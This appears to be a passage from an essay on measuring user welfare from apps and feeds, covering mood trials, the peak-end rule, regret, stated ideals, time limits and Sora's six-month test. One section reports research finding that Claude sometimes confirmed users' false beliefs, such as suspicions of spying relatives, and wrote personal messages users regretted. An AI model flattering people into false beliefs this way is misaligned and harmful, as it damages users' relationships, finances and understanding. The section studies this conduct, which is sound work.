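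The effect is less trivial when compared with the app's 2-point lead for the constructed user, because a drop of 0.2 points in the next day's mood would cancel that lead. If people's average mood has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations is 0.6 points, three times that drop. The user might not notice a change of that size.

The averages may also hide large differences between people. An effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone gains a little, or that one person in ten gains 0.6 and the others nothing. Allcott and colleagues' largest estimate for Instagram was 0.111, among women aged 18 to 24, but they had not planned this comparison. Heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light users, which is surprising if time on the platform causes the harm.

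The samples probably leave out many of the people who value the platforms most. Fewer than 1 percent of those invited completed the later trial, and all of them had been willing to leave for $25 a week. They also left while their friends stayed, so the results include any downside of missing out and can't show how people would feel if everyone left together.

We could measure a platform's effect on mood perfectly and still not know what the platform is worth. Someone may value Facebook highly for helping them find a flat or keep in touch with a cousin, without usually being in a better mood because of it. *Digital addiction* cites estimates that individual platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of benefit a year beyond what they pay. Those estimates are based on people's choices, while the deactivation trials measure feelings, so both can be right. The trials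 are still evidence against the claim that Facebook makes its typical user much happier than other apps would.

Mood questions can also miss the benefits of using a product less. In another experiment that Allcott and colleagues describe, researchers paid people to use social media less, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Their overall wellbeing score rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

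## Using regret and other judgements made afterwards

People who look back on an evening can consider things that a mood rating leaves out. By the next morning, the constructed user knows how little they slept and whether they finished the essay that was due. The urge to open the app has usually passed too, so a notification is less likely to sway their judgement.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made himself use TikTok while his company was building a video app. Ten minutes before bed grew to an hour, and then to three hours on a Saturday afternoon, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026). He said he was "really enjoying it in the moment", but he deleted the app. His use and enjoyment both counted in TikTok's favour and only his later judgement counted against it, yet he trusted that judgement enough to act on it.

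Judgements made afterwards can also be mistaken. Like Parfit after his evening with *King Lear*, people know only the evening they had. The constructed user may regret the videos because they imagine they would have slept for eight hours instead, when they would have lain awake. They may also underrate a reward from a distance, as Bernheim and Rangel warned.

### What people remember of an episode

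People can misjudge an experience within minutes of its ending, as most participants did in the cold-water experiment when they chose to repeat the longer trial. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had participants report their discomfort throughout each trial on a meter from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, average discomfort was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. It fell by 2.7 points during the long trial's extra half-minute, as the water warmed slightly.

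Participants' choices depended on how much relief they felt at the end. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no relief, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

Most participants remembered which trial was longer but didn't use that information when choosing. Their judgements of length were almost unrelated to their choices (a correlation of 0.16). They misjudged the discomfort, on average rating the long trial as causing less of it overall. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep their hand in the water.

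They explain the result by the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In an earlier study, people read ratings of someone else's discomfort, taken every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8 much worse than the series 2, 5, 8, 4. The ratings add up to 15 in the first series and 19 in the second, so the second person suffered more. But the average of the worst and last ratings is (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for the first and (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 for the second, which matches people's judgements. Another study followed patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and found that its length had no significant effect on how bad they later said it was.

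Suppose the constructed user's best clip of the evening rates 80, and the last minute rates 45 because the user has just noticed that it is one in the morning. The average of peak and end is 62.5. If the last minute had rated 75, that average would rise by 15 points, to 77.5, while the average over all 90 minutes would rise by only a third of a point. People who stop when they notice the time may therefore remember an evening as worse than it was, and a company could improve the memory by changing a single clip.

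Later research supports the peak-end rule but makes it look like less of a problem for using later ratings. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 estimates and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-and-end ratings and later evaluations. Duration had practically no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. A later rating can therefore be a fair guide to how pleasant an evening typically was, even if it is little help in judging whether the evening went on too long. Researchers have to ask about the amount of time directly, for example with a question about how many of the 90 minutes the user would take back.

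The rule also seems to apply less in some situations than in others. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) collected 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people over about four weeks, then asked them to look back. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced the later judgements, but how much depended on how the researchers worded the question. The best or worst week also influenced those judgements more than the best or worst moment did.

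*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which the influence of peaks and ends weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. People then relied more on their general knowledge of that kind of event than on its details. The paper also describes research in which the average of people's feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted how they rated a whole day, and endings hardly mattered. Watching a video feed is seldom as intense as holding a hand in cold water, so peaks and ends may distort people's later judgements of it less.

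Whether to aim for good experiences or good memories is also a moral question. A doctor can sometimes prolong a painful procedure so that it ends more gently, which causes more pain but leaves the patient remembering the procedure as less bad. In *More pain or less?* (1996), the philosopher John Broome considers whether the doctor should do this. One argument for doing it is that a patient who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable may come back for the next one, which could save their life. Improving someone's memory of a late night on an app is harder to defend if the main effect is that they stay up again the next night.

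### The next day and years later

Regret changes with time, and can even shift from one option to the other. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), the marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan compared how people felt about recent and more distant choices between work and pleasure. ("Hyperopia" is long-sightedness, here meaning too much concern for the future.) Guilt about having indulged faded with time, while people who had chosen work increasingly felt they had missed out on pleasure, and so regretted their choice more.

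Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has to choose between revising and going out with friends. The next day, they would rate their guilt at 6 out of 10 if they had gone out, and their sense of missing out at 2 if they had stayed in. Five years later, the guilt would be 1 and the sense of missing out 5. Someone using these ratings to judge what the student ought to do would choose revising if they surveyed the student the next day, and going out if they waited five years.

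Kivetz and Keinan considered whether this is just part of a broader pattern in which people come to regret what they didn't do more than what they did. They favoured an explanation based on feelings of guilt and of missing out. Two other explanations are worth checking. People asked about a distant choice can only pick one they still remember, which may be unusual. They also know how things turned out, and someone who passed the exam comfortably may wish they had revised less. In that case, their regret has changed because they have learned something, so the later judgement deserves more weight.

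The later judgement isn't always better, though. When guilt fades, a person may have got over an exaggerated reaction, or may have stopped noticing a lasting harm, such as a lower grade. Some regret over indulgence also lasts, as with the many smokers who wish they had never started.

Regret about an indulgence such as watching a video feed may fade or grow, depending on what the videos replaced. If the hypothetical user watched instead of revising, the guilt may well fade. But if they turned down an evening with friends to stay in and watch, they missed a pleasure, and on Kivetz and Keinan's account the regret should grow. A useful survey would record the alternative at the time, then ask the same people how much they regret that evening's choice a day, a month and a year later.

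### Regret and moral disapproval

People also regret things because they believe they are wrong, whatever the consequences. In their studies of people who use pornography, the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues asked how much people used it, whether they morally disapproved of it and whether they felt addicted to it. People who disapproved were more likely to feel addicted, and in some of the studies disapproval predicted this better than the amount of use did. Two people who watch equally often may therefore give very different answers about whether they have a problem.

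Part of this link may come from how the researchers measured perceived addiction. Several of these studies used a questionnaire that includes statements about feeling ashamed after viewing. People who think pornography is wrong will probably agree with those statements even if they find it easy to stop. Scoring the statements about control and shame separately reduces the problem.

People who disapprove of their own behaviour may also be more accurate than they seem when they say they feel addicted. They have more reason to try to stop, so they are more likely to find out that they can't. Someone who has never tried to cut down may have just as little control without knowing it. Comparing people who have made similar attempts to stop would help separate moral judgement from a real loss of control.

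Moral regret can still be correct. If people would continue to disapprove of their use after reflection, it conflicts with something they value, and anyone who takes reflective preferences as the standard has to count that conflict. But their regret is weak evidence of compulsive use, and even weaker evidence about people who don't share their moral views.

The source of the regret also affects what would help. A timer may be enough for someone who watches for longer than they planned, but someone who thinks the activity is wrong in itself will regret even the first five minutes. Short videos attract less moral condemnation than pornography, but people can still feel ashamed of watching them, as the educated television viewers in Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi's research did. Asking the constructed user both "Did you watch for longer than you meant to?" and "Do you think less of yourself for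 watching?" would reveal more than a single question about regret.

### Regret in conversations with an AI assistant

Companies can also look for regret that people express without being asked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for it in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. An AI model classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private exchanges.

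The researchers looked for three problems. The assistant might leave a user with false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It might make value judgements for the user, such as whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable. Or it might do personal things for the user, such as writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. The model rated each conversation's potential for each problem, from none to severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that the problem had occurred.

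For value judgements and actions, Sharma and colleagues counted expressions of regret or resentment as such signs, for example "I can't believe I listened to what you said" and "I resent that I didn't listen to my gut". For false beliefs, they looked instead for signs that the user had adopted the belief or acted on it.

The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and regretted it at once. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048 percent, or about 720 conversations. They found no cases involving value judgements in this sample.

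They then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This sample did include cases involving value judgements. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample.

| What might go wrong | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
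|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

The ratings can't show how often people who follow risky advice come to regret it, although the table seems to show people approving of such advice at first and changing their minds once they have acted on it. The low ratings are partly due to how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, so these users were likely to dislike the conversation. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and was delighted with the reply would not be in this group.

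The high ratings for risky conversations don't have this problem and were consistent across subjects, so they are better evidence that quick approval doesn't show whether people will have regrets later. They still don't prove that users prefer risky answers, because people chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Counting expressions of regret will usually miss most of it, because several things have to happen before a researcher can see any:

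visible regret = share harmed × share of those who realise it × share of those who then say so in the conversation

In an invented example, if 10 percent of users suffer harm, half of them realise it and a fifth of those return to say so, only 1 percent of users report harm (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01). A user who loses a friend over a message may never reopen the conversation in which Claude wrote it. Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not connect a complaint in a new conversation with the advice in an old one. They think their figures are probably a lower bound.

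Classification errors could also make the figures too high. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential for actions against the user's values, and roughly 270 of these, or 2 percent, showed signs of such actions. If the model wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the 13,000 as showing these signs, about half of the 270 cases would be false alarms. A company could get a better estimate by contacting a random sample of users a month after they asked for personal advice, whether or not they had come back.

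Even a perfect follow-up survey would miss people who still hold a false belief. Most users who took on false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret, although some had lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble. Anthropic notes in its summary that these users continued to rate the conversations favourably. A man convinced that his brother is spying on him won't regret cutting off contact, and may be grateful to the assistant that confirmed his suspicions.

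The case for hindsight assumes that people learn what their choices led to. This man knows that he no longer speaks to his brother, but he doesn't know that he had no good reason to break off contact. His approval would end if he learned the facts, as would Alfred's wish for the robot puppy to be happy. If a product may have changed what people believe, someone has to check those beliefs before treating a lack of regret as a good sign. An outsider can check whether the brother is a spy without taking a position on how the man should live.

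### Sora's six-month test

OpenAI promised to judge its Sora app by how users felt about it in hindsight. The app, launched on 30 September 2025, had a feed of short AI-generated videos and let people insert themselves and their friends into them. In *Sora 2*, Altman acknowledged that such a service could become addictive and said that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would close the service.

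The rule is good in some ways because it concerns people's lives rather than their mood during a clip, compares using the app with not using it, and commits the company to act on a bad result. OpenAI also had a way to ask users about this, since its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes a built-in system for periodically polling them about their wellbeing.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, six days before the app's first public users would have had six months of use to look back on. The app shut down on 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. OpenAI's statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, also mentions growing demand for computing. Altman explained the decision by saying "It's always about compute" in his first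 interview afterwards, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora also cost about $1 million a day and that its users fell from about a million to about 500,000. Altman did have concerns about addiction, but Business Today (2026) reports them in connection with OpenAI's abandoned plan to build Sora into ChatGPT.

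OpenAI appears never to have published a result of the six-month test. In its launch post, the company promised polls but gave no date for publishing the answers. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), from February, mentions neither the test nor any findings. It lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals for choosing videos, but no answers about wellbeing. The company's public explanations for the closure don't mention a survey either, and *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* covers practical matters such as exporting videos and deleting data. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether OpenAI ran the test or, if it did, whether Sora passed.

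We can't infer the missing result from the fall in use, because people may leave an app that harmed them or one that merely bored them. But the fall does show why the rule needed to define "users". If OpenAI had surveyed the remaining 500,000 and 60 percent had said that Sora improved their lives, Sora would have passed. Among the full million, the figure would have been 30 percent if the other 500,000 had all left because Sora made their lives worse, or 80 percent if they had all benefited before leaving. A survey of current users alone can't distinguish between these cases.

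A majority rule also ignores how much people gain or lose. Sora could pass if 51 percent of users thought their lives were slightly better and 49 percent thought theirs were much worse. After six months, people would probably answer from their general opinion of AI video instead of remembering particular evenings, so the reputation of AI video could affect the result. Six months is also a long time to wait when a company adjusts its feed every week, which is one reason some researchers train AI systems on simulated hindsight.

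The hardest part of Altman's question is imagining six months without Sora. OpenAI could have avoided this because the app was invitation-only at first. It could have invited some groups of friends at random, kept others waiting, and asked everyone in all the groups the same questions about their lives. Randomising whole groups would have captured the effect of friends joining together. The survey would also have had to include people who joined and later stopped using the app.

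## Asking for ideals and testing them with commitments

A company that wants to know whether people would like to use its product less can ask them today how they would like to use it, rather than waiting six months and asking them to imagine life without it. Because these answers are easy to give, a careful researcher will want to test them, for example by offering people a way to hold themselves to their ideal and seeing whether they take it.

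### Amount, content and conditions

An ideal can concern how much people use a product, what they get from it, or when and where they use it. Allcott and colleagues asked 1,933 American adults about the amount, starting with whether they had used their smartphone too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks. About 42 percent said the right amount, and only 0.5 percent said too little. The rest said too much, and would ideally have cut their use by 34 percent on average. The average participant wanted 22 percent less Facebook, but no change in email, news or maps, and slightly more music and podcasts.

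Questions about content ask people to judge particular items. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. A weakness of such ratings is that people can ask for more of everything. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) avoided this by giving each person ten coins to divide among eight posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

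People can also describe the content they want in general terms. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people either filled in a questionnaire about their values or adjusted controls for values such as caring and achievement, and a program re-ranked their own Twitter feeds to match. They could usually tell the new ranking from the original without being told which was which, but found it harder when the program combined many values. This comparison is a useful check that a system has captured an ideal, though it doesn't show that anyone is better off with the new feed.

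The conditions of use matter as well as the amount, because people can use something as much as they want to overall but still use it at the wrong times, such as in bed. Asking "When would you rather not use it at all?" would identify those times, and the answer is easy to compare with a phone's log.

### Why words alone are weak evidence

As Bernheim observed, people are tempted to give survey answers that make them look good, so someone who is content with 90 minutes of videos a day may tell a researcher that their ideal is 40 minutes. People can also state an ideal without giving anything up for it. If a researcher asks separately about sleep, work, exercise, reading and time with friends, a person's ideal day can easily add up to 27 hours.

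People also misjudge what drives their own choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 office workers pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 emails differed in how urgent they were, how much effort a reply would take, how important the sender was and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered to them.

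Participants ranked urgency first among the four factors, with an average rank of 2.06, but its overall correlation with their choices was about zero. The effort of replying had the strongest correlation, at 0.60. A rule that weighted the factors as participants had ranked them predicted 57.7 percent of the choices. Weighting all four equally did slightly better, at 58.9 percent, and weights based on the choices themselves reached 61.3 percent.

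Lai and colleagues suggest that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work, and that urgent emails are easier to remember because they are stressful. People's answers support this. They mentioned urgency in 20 percent of the reasons they gave right after choosing, but in 66 percent of their reflections at the end.

The error may be smaller than it looks. Effort came a close second in people's rankings, at 2.18. The best-performing weights also had an advantage because they came from the same choices they were used to predict, and those choices were only answers about imaginary emails.

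People can also be wrong about their reasons without being wrong about their ideals. The constructed user may not know why they open the app at midnight but still be right that they would rather be asleep. The study is therefore a better argument against asking people *why* they use something than against asking how much they would like to use it.

### A bonus and a limit

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested ideals against behaviour in a three-month experiment with the same American adults. They define addiction as self-control problems combined with habit formation, in which using a product today makes a person use it more later. The experiment had one treatment for self-control problems and another for habit formation.

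The researchers recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a combined 153 minutes a day. The researchers call all of this social media use.

To measure habit formation, they offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. As mentioned earlier, this bonus reduced daily use by 56 minutes, or 39 percent. These people still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less, or about 8 percent, in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had apparently made it easier to keep using them less, although the lasting effect could have other causes, such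 as online friendships lapsing.

Participants predicted this lasting effect fairly accurately but barely acted on it. They knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, and starting early would have made it easier to earn. Their response in those weeks was about 12 percent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants set daily time limits on any app. New limits took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Depending on their group, people could then extend the limit at once, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

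The limits were optional and people weren't paid to use them, but 89 percent set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 percent still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. People with limits were less likely to say they lost sleep because of their phones or used them mindlessly, and more likely to say their phones made their lives better. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

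The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if people had kept to them, but people often extended them, and use fell by 22 minutes. About half of that time went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. The bonus caused no detectable shift of this kind.

### How the model reaches 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of use. That is about twice the effect of the limits, and the difference comes from an economic model.

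Suppose that *x* hours of use a day are worth *u*(*x*) dollars to a person who is planning ahead. When the moment comes, the person acts as if they were worth

*u*(*x*) + *γx*

where *γ* is temptation, measured in dollars per hour. The bonus shows how people trade money for time. Paying $2.50 an hour cut daily use by 56 minutes, or 0.933 hours, so it would take about 2.50 / 0.933 = $2.68 an hour to cut daily use by a full hour. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 0.405 hours, in their first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, then *γ* = 0.405 × 2.68, or about $1.09 an hour. In other words, temptation increases use as much as a payment of $1.09 an hour would.

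The model then adds habit. Its estimates imply that each minute of a lasting reduction weakens the habit enough to remove another 0.49 minutes. If *d* is the full reduction in the long run,

*d* = 24.3 + 0.49*d*

which gives *d* = 24.3 / 0.51, or about 48 minutes. That is 31 percent of 153.

So the experiment observed about half of this reduction, and the rest comes from the model. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, which counts against the model, because weaker habits should have reduced use further. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. But the 31 percent could also be too low. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely given how often people extended them, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a higher figure. The 16 percent is the safer estimate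 of how much limits reduce use, and the 31 percent is a reasonable but much less certain estimate of how much use people would not have chosen in advance.

### What overuse costs

Someone can plan to eat one slice of cake, eat two, regret the second and still be glad that the bakery exists. The same can be true of social media. Even if people would not have chosen a third of their use in advance, how much they lose depends on how much worse that time is than what they would have done instead.

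In the model, the first excess minute is worth almost as much as whatever else the person could have done, and the last is worth $1.09 an hour less. The average loss is half of that, so the daily loss is 0.405 hours × $1.09 / 2, or about $0.22, which comes to $4.62 per person over three weeks. When the researchers offered people a choice between money and keeping the limits for another three weeks, they gave up a similar amount, $4.20 on average, to keep them.

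In their 2026 review of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues scale the loss up to 254 million American users and get about $20 billion a year. The estimates mentioned earlier put a single platform's benefit at $50 billion a year or more. If these figures are roughly right, overuse takes away a modest part of what people gain but does not make the products harmful overall.

The $4.62 figure for harm, however, leaves out the effects of a long-standing habit, such as less peace of mind or more contact with friends, which the experiment couldn't measure. The estimates of benefit may also be too high if people value a platform partly because everyone else is on it.

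Some people also have much bigger self-control problems than the average. These problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. In the model, doubling a person's temptation doubles both the excess minutes and the loss from the worst of those minutes, so the total loss quadruples. Someone who overuses the apps by 100 minutes a day, about twice the average, would lose roughly $20 in three weeks.

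The experiment also has limits. It ran early in the coronavirus pandemic, when most participants said they were using their phones more, though their answers about ideal use were similar to those they gave about 2019. It predates most short-form video, and TikTok was not among the six apps, so the figures may not apply to a product like the constructed user's. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and adjusting the sample to look more like the American population increases the estimated effect of self-control problems.

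The 89 percent in particular may not carry over to ordinary life. The surveys led people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect. Before the experiment, only 5 percent of people were using an app to limit their phone use. Some of the others may not have known such tools existed or found them too easy to override.

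### Films in the queue and films on the screen

People also make plans when they choose something now to enjoy later. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied 4,474 customers of an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers ranked the films they wanted in an online queue, kept up to three at home and paid no late fees. The queue recorded what they planned to watch, and their return dates roughly indicated which films they watched first.

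The researchers scored each film by how much people feel they should watch it, as with a documentary, rather than want to watch it, as with an action film. Customers kept films with higher scores longer. The model predicts that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers returned about 12 percent of pairs of films in the reverse of their queue order. This was 1.3 percentage points more likely when the film they had ranked higher in the queue also had the higher score.

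These effects are small. The true effect may be larger, because some customers received the second film after they had watched the first and so had no chance to change their minds. But in most cases the plan and the later choice agreed.

It can also be sensible to leave a documentary on the shelf, so that it is ready for the rare evening when one is in the mood. Milkman and colleagues reply that customers kept worthy films for less extra time as they gained experience, which they would have had no reason to do if the delay had been useful. But experienced customers may just have become better at predicting their moods. When the researchers asked 121 other people why they had returned films out of order, 64 percent said the lighter film had been more appealing at the time, and 31 percent said they were saving the worthier one for the right mood.

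The gap narrowed with experience, and customers did not start renting less worthy films. But nobody asked them how much they enjoyed what they watched, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off following their queues.

### Feeds that follow people's ideals

Khambatta and colleagues compared how people felt after following each kind of preference. They trained one program to predict which article a person would actually most want to read, and another to predict which article the person would ideally most want to read. They then gave recommendations to 6,488 new people. The table covers the 2,504 people in these groups for whom the two programs would have picked different articles. Every row except the first shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

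| | Article people actually wanted | Article people ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Recommending articles that matched people's ideals made them feel better off but reduced both clicks and enjoyment. People who received these articles also said they would pay more for the service. All participants had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it.

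The gains are less independent of the ideals than they appear. Someone who believes they ought to read about personal finance will probably say that an article on it made them better off, even if they never use the advice. People also rated only a single article and predicted whether they would return, while a trial lasting several months could record whether they did.

A feed that follows people's wishes can also have effects they didn't ask for. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what users would engage with, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Users said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better overall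 (by 0.06 standard deviations), and liked its political tweets less (by 0.18).

The researchers then worked out what each user would have seen if Twitter had ranked these tweets by the user's own answers. The new feeds contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feeds also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Choosing the less hostile tweet when a user wanted two equally reduced the attacks without reducing the share of tweets from opponents.

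This was a simulation with only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the sample had included more such tweets. Nobody used the new feeds, so the study can't show how people would have responded to them over time.

Kim and colleagues found less narrowing among 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. In a one-minute test, participants engaged with unreliable news sources about as much as with reliable ones, but gave far more of their ten coins to the reliable ones. They then built an ideal feed from 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Compared with a ranking by likes and other engagement, these feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and had a similar mix of political views. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying.

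People preferred feeds they had just made themselves, which isn't surprising. The researchers also left out people whose behaviour matched their ideals, so the study can't show how common a gap between the two is. Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two were deliberately thinking like a company, and the other two wanted trustworthy news but didn't know which sources to trust.

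The Twitter result may differ because Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues' participants decided what somebody else should see. People may favour balance more readily in other people's feeds than in their own. A system that asks about ideals should therefore ask what people want for themselves, and treat their views on what everyone should see as a separate question.

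### Whether the plan should win

All of these studies can be read as conflicts between what a person plans and what they later do, and a critic may ask why the plan should take priority. When the hypothetical user sets a limit on Sunday, they don't know that Tuesday will be exhausting or that a friend will post something funny on Wednesday. They do know when they extend the limit on those evenings, which is also when they would have to go without the app.

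The usual reply to the worry that people state ideals just to look good is that people also pay for limits on their use. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 58 percent of those with limits gave up some money to keep them, and 20 percent gave up more than $10. Paying for a limit is a choice, so anyone who accepts 90 minutes of use as evidence of what a person values has to accept the purchase of a limit as evidence too.

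In earlier research, Carrera and colleagues found that people sometimes accept a commitment because they misunderstand it or because a researcher seems to want them to. Allcott and colleagues give reasons to think this explains little of their own result. Their participants kept limits for 12 weeks instead of accepting a single unfamiliar offer, and those who valued the limits more also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down.

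But payment shows only that the planner is sincere. The person who later waits 20 minutes to reopen an app also gives up something, so if willingness to make a sacrifice gave a person authority, both would have some.

A better argument for the plan is that most people kept their limits after living with them. By the last weeks of the experiment, they had been through the tiring Tuesdays and funny posts the critic has in mind, and they could have removed the limits for the following day. Their decision to continue drew on experience they didn't have on the first day.

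This argument supports limits that people can extend after a wait. If an urge to open an app passes within a few minutes, a person who still wants to open it after the wait probably has some other reason. Suppose the constructed user sets a limit of 40 minutes with a 20-minute wait, reaches it on 25 evenings in a month, and extends it on five. On the other 20 evenings, the user could have kept watching but didn't, which is much better evidence for the ideal than the original answer of 40. If the five extensions all fall on Fridays, the user's real ideal may be 40 minutes on most days and more on Fridays.

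## Finding out why the measures disagree

The same gap between use and ideals can have several causes, and a remedy for one can do harm if the cause is another. Turning off notifications may help someone who opens an app because notifications trigger an urge, but someone who opens it for fear of being left out may only miss more of what their friends are saying. To tell these users apart, a researcher can vary one thing about the product and see which measures change. The table lists common patterns, their possible causes and a test for each.

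| Pattern | Possible cause | Test | Result that would support this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High use, low enjoyment | Wanting set off by cues | Turn off notifications | Use falls, and the user doesn't mind |
| High use, low enjoyment | Convenience | Add a short delay before the app opens | Use falls, whether or not a notification came first |
| High use, low enjoyment | Fear of exclusion | Have friends quit too | The user is glad to stop with friends, but not alone |
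| High enjoyment, high regret | Real later costs | Record sleep, mood and work the next day | Regret is highest after the most costly evenings |
| High enjoyment, high regret | Guilt from a norm | Ask about shame and later costs separately | Regret stays high when there was no later cost |
| Use above the ideal | Weak self-control | Offer a limit that the user can lift | The user sets the limit and mostly keeps to it |
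| Use above the ideal | An ideal held for show | Ask anonymously | The ideal moves up towards actual use |
| High ideal, low use | Effort | Make the activity easier to start | Use rises |
| High ideal, low use | An ideal held for show | Ask anonymously | The ideal moves down towards actual use |

Some of these tests are ambiguous on their own. A delay can reduce use by adding effort or by giving an urge time to pass. If it mainly prevents visits that follow a notification, the second explanation is more likely. Anonymity removes the wish to impress a researcher, but people can feel guilty in private, so an answer that stays the same when given anonymously may still come from a norm.

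### Two results for the constructed user

Suppose a researcher silences the constructed user's notifications from the app on 14 randomly chosen days out of 28. If daily use has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the standard error of the difference between silent and ordinary days is 30 × √(2/14), or about 11 minutes, so the test can detect only a large effect.

On silent days, use might fall from 90 minutes to 50 and regretted minutes from 50 to 12, while the average rating rises from 62 to 66. If the remaining minutes feel as they did before, the 40 lost minutes averaged (90 × 62 − 50 × 66) / 40 = 57, which is below the 60 for other leisure. In that case, the notifications were causing use that the user mostly regretted and enjoyed less than the alternatives. If the user also leaves the notifications off after the trial, there is little reason to count those 40 minutes as a sign of what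 the user values.

Use might instead fall only to 86 minutes, which could easily be chance, while regret barely changes. The researcher then asks the user to leave the app for one week alone and for another week with five close friends. After the week alone, the user feels left out and wants $30 to repeat it, but would gladly repeat the week with friends for nothing. This is the trap Bursztyn and colleagues looked for among students. A 40-minute limit for this user alone could make things worse, while a limit shared by the group might help everyone in it.

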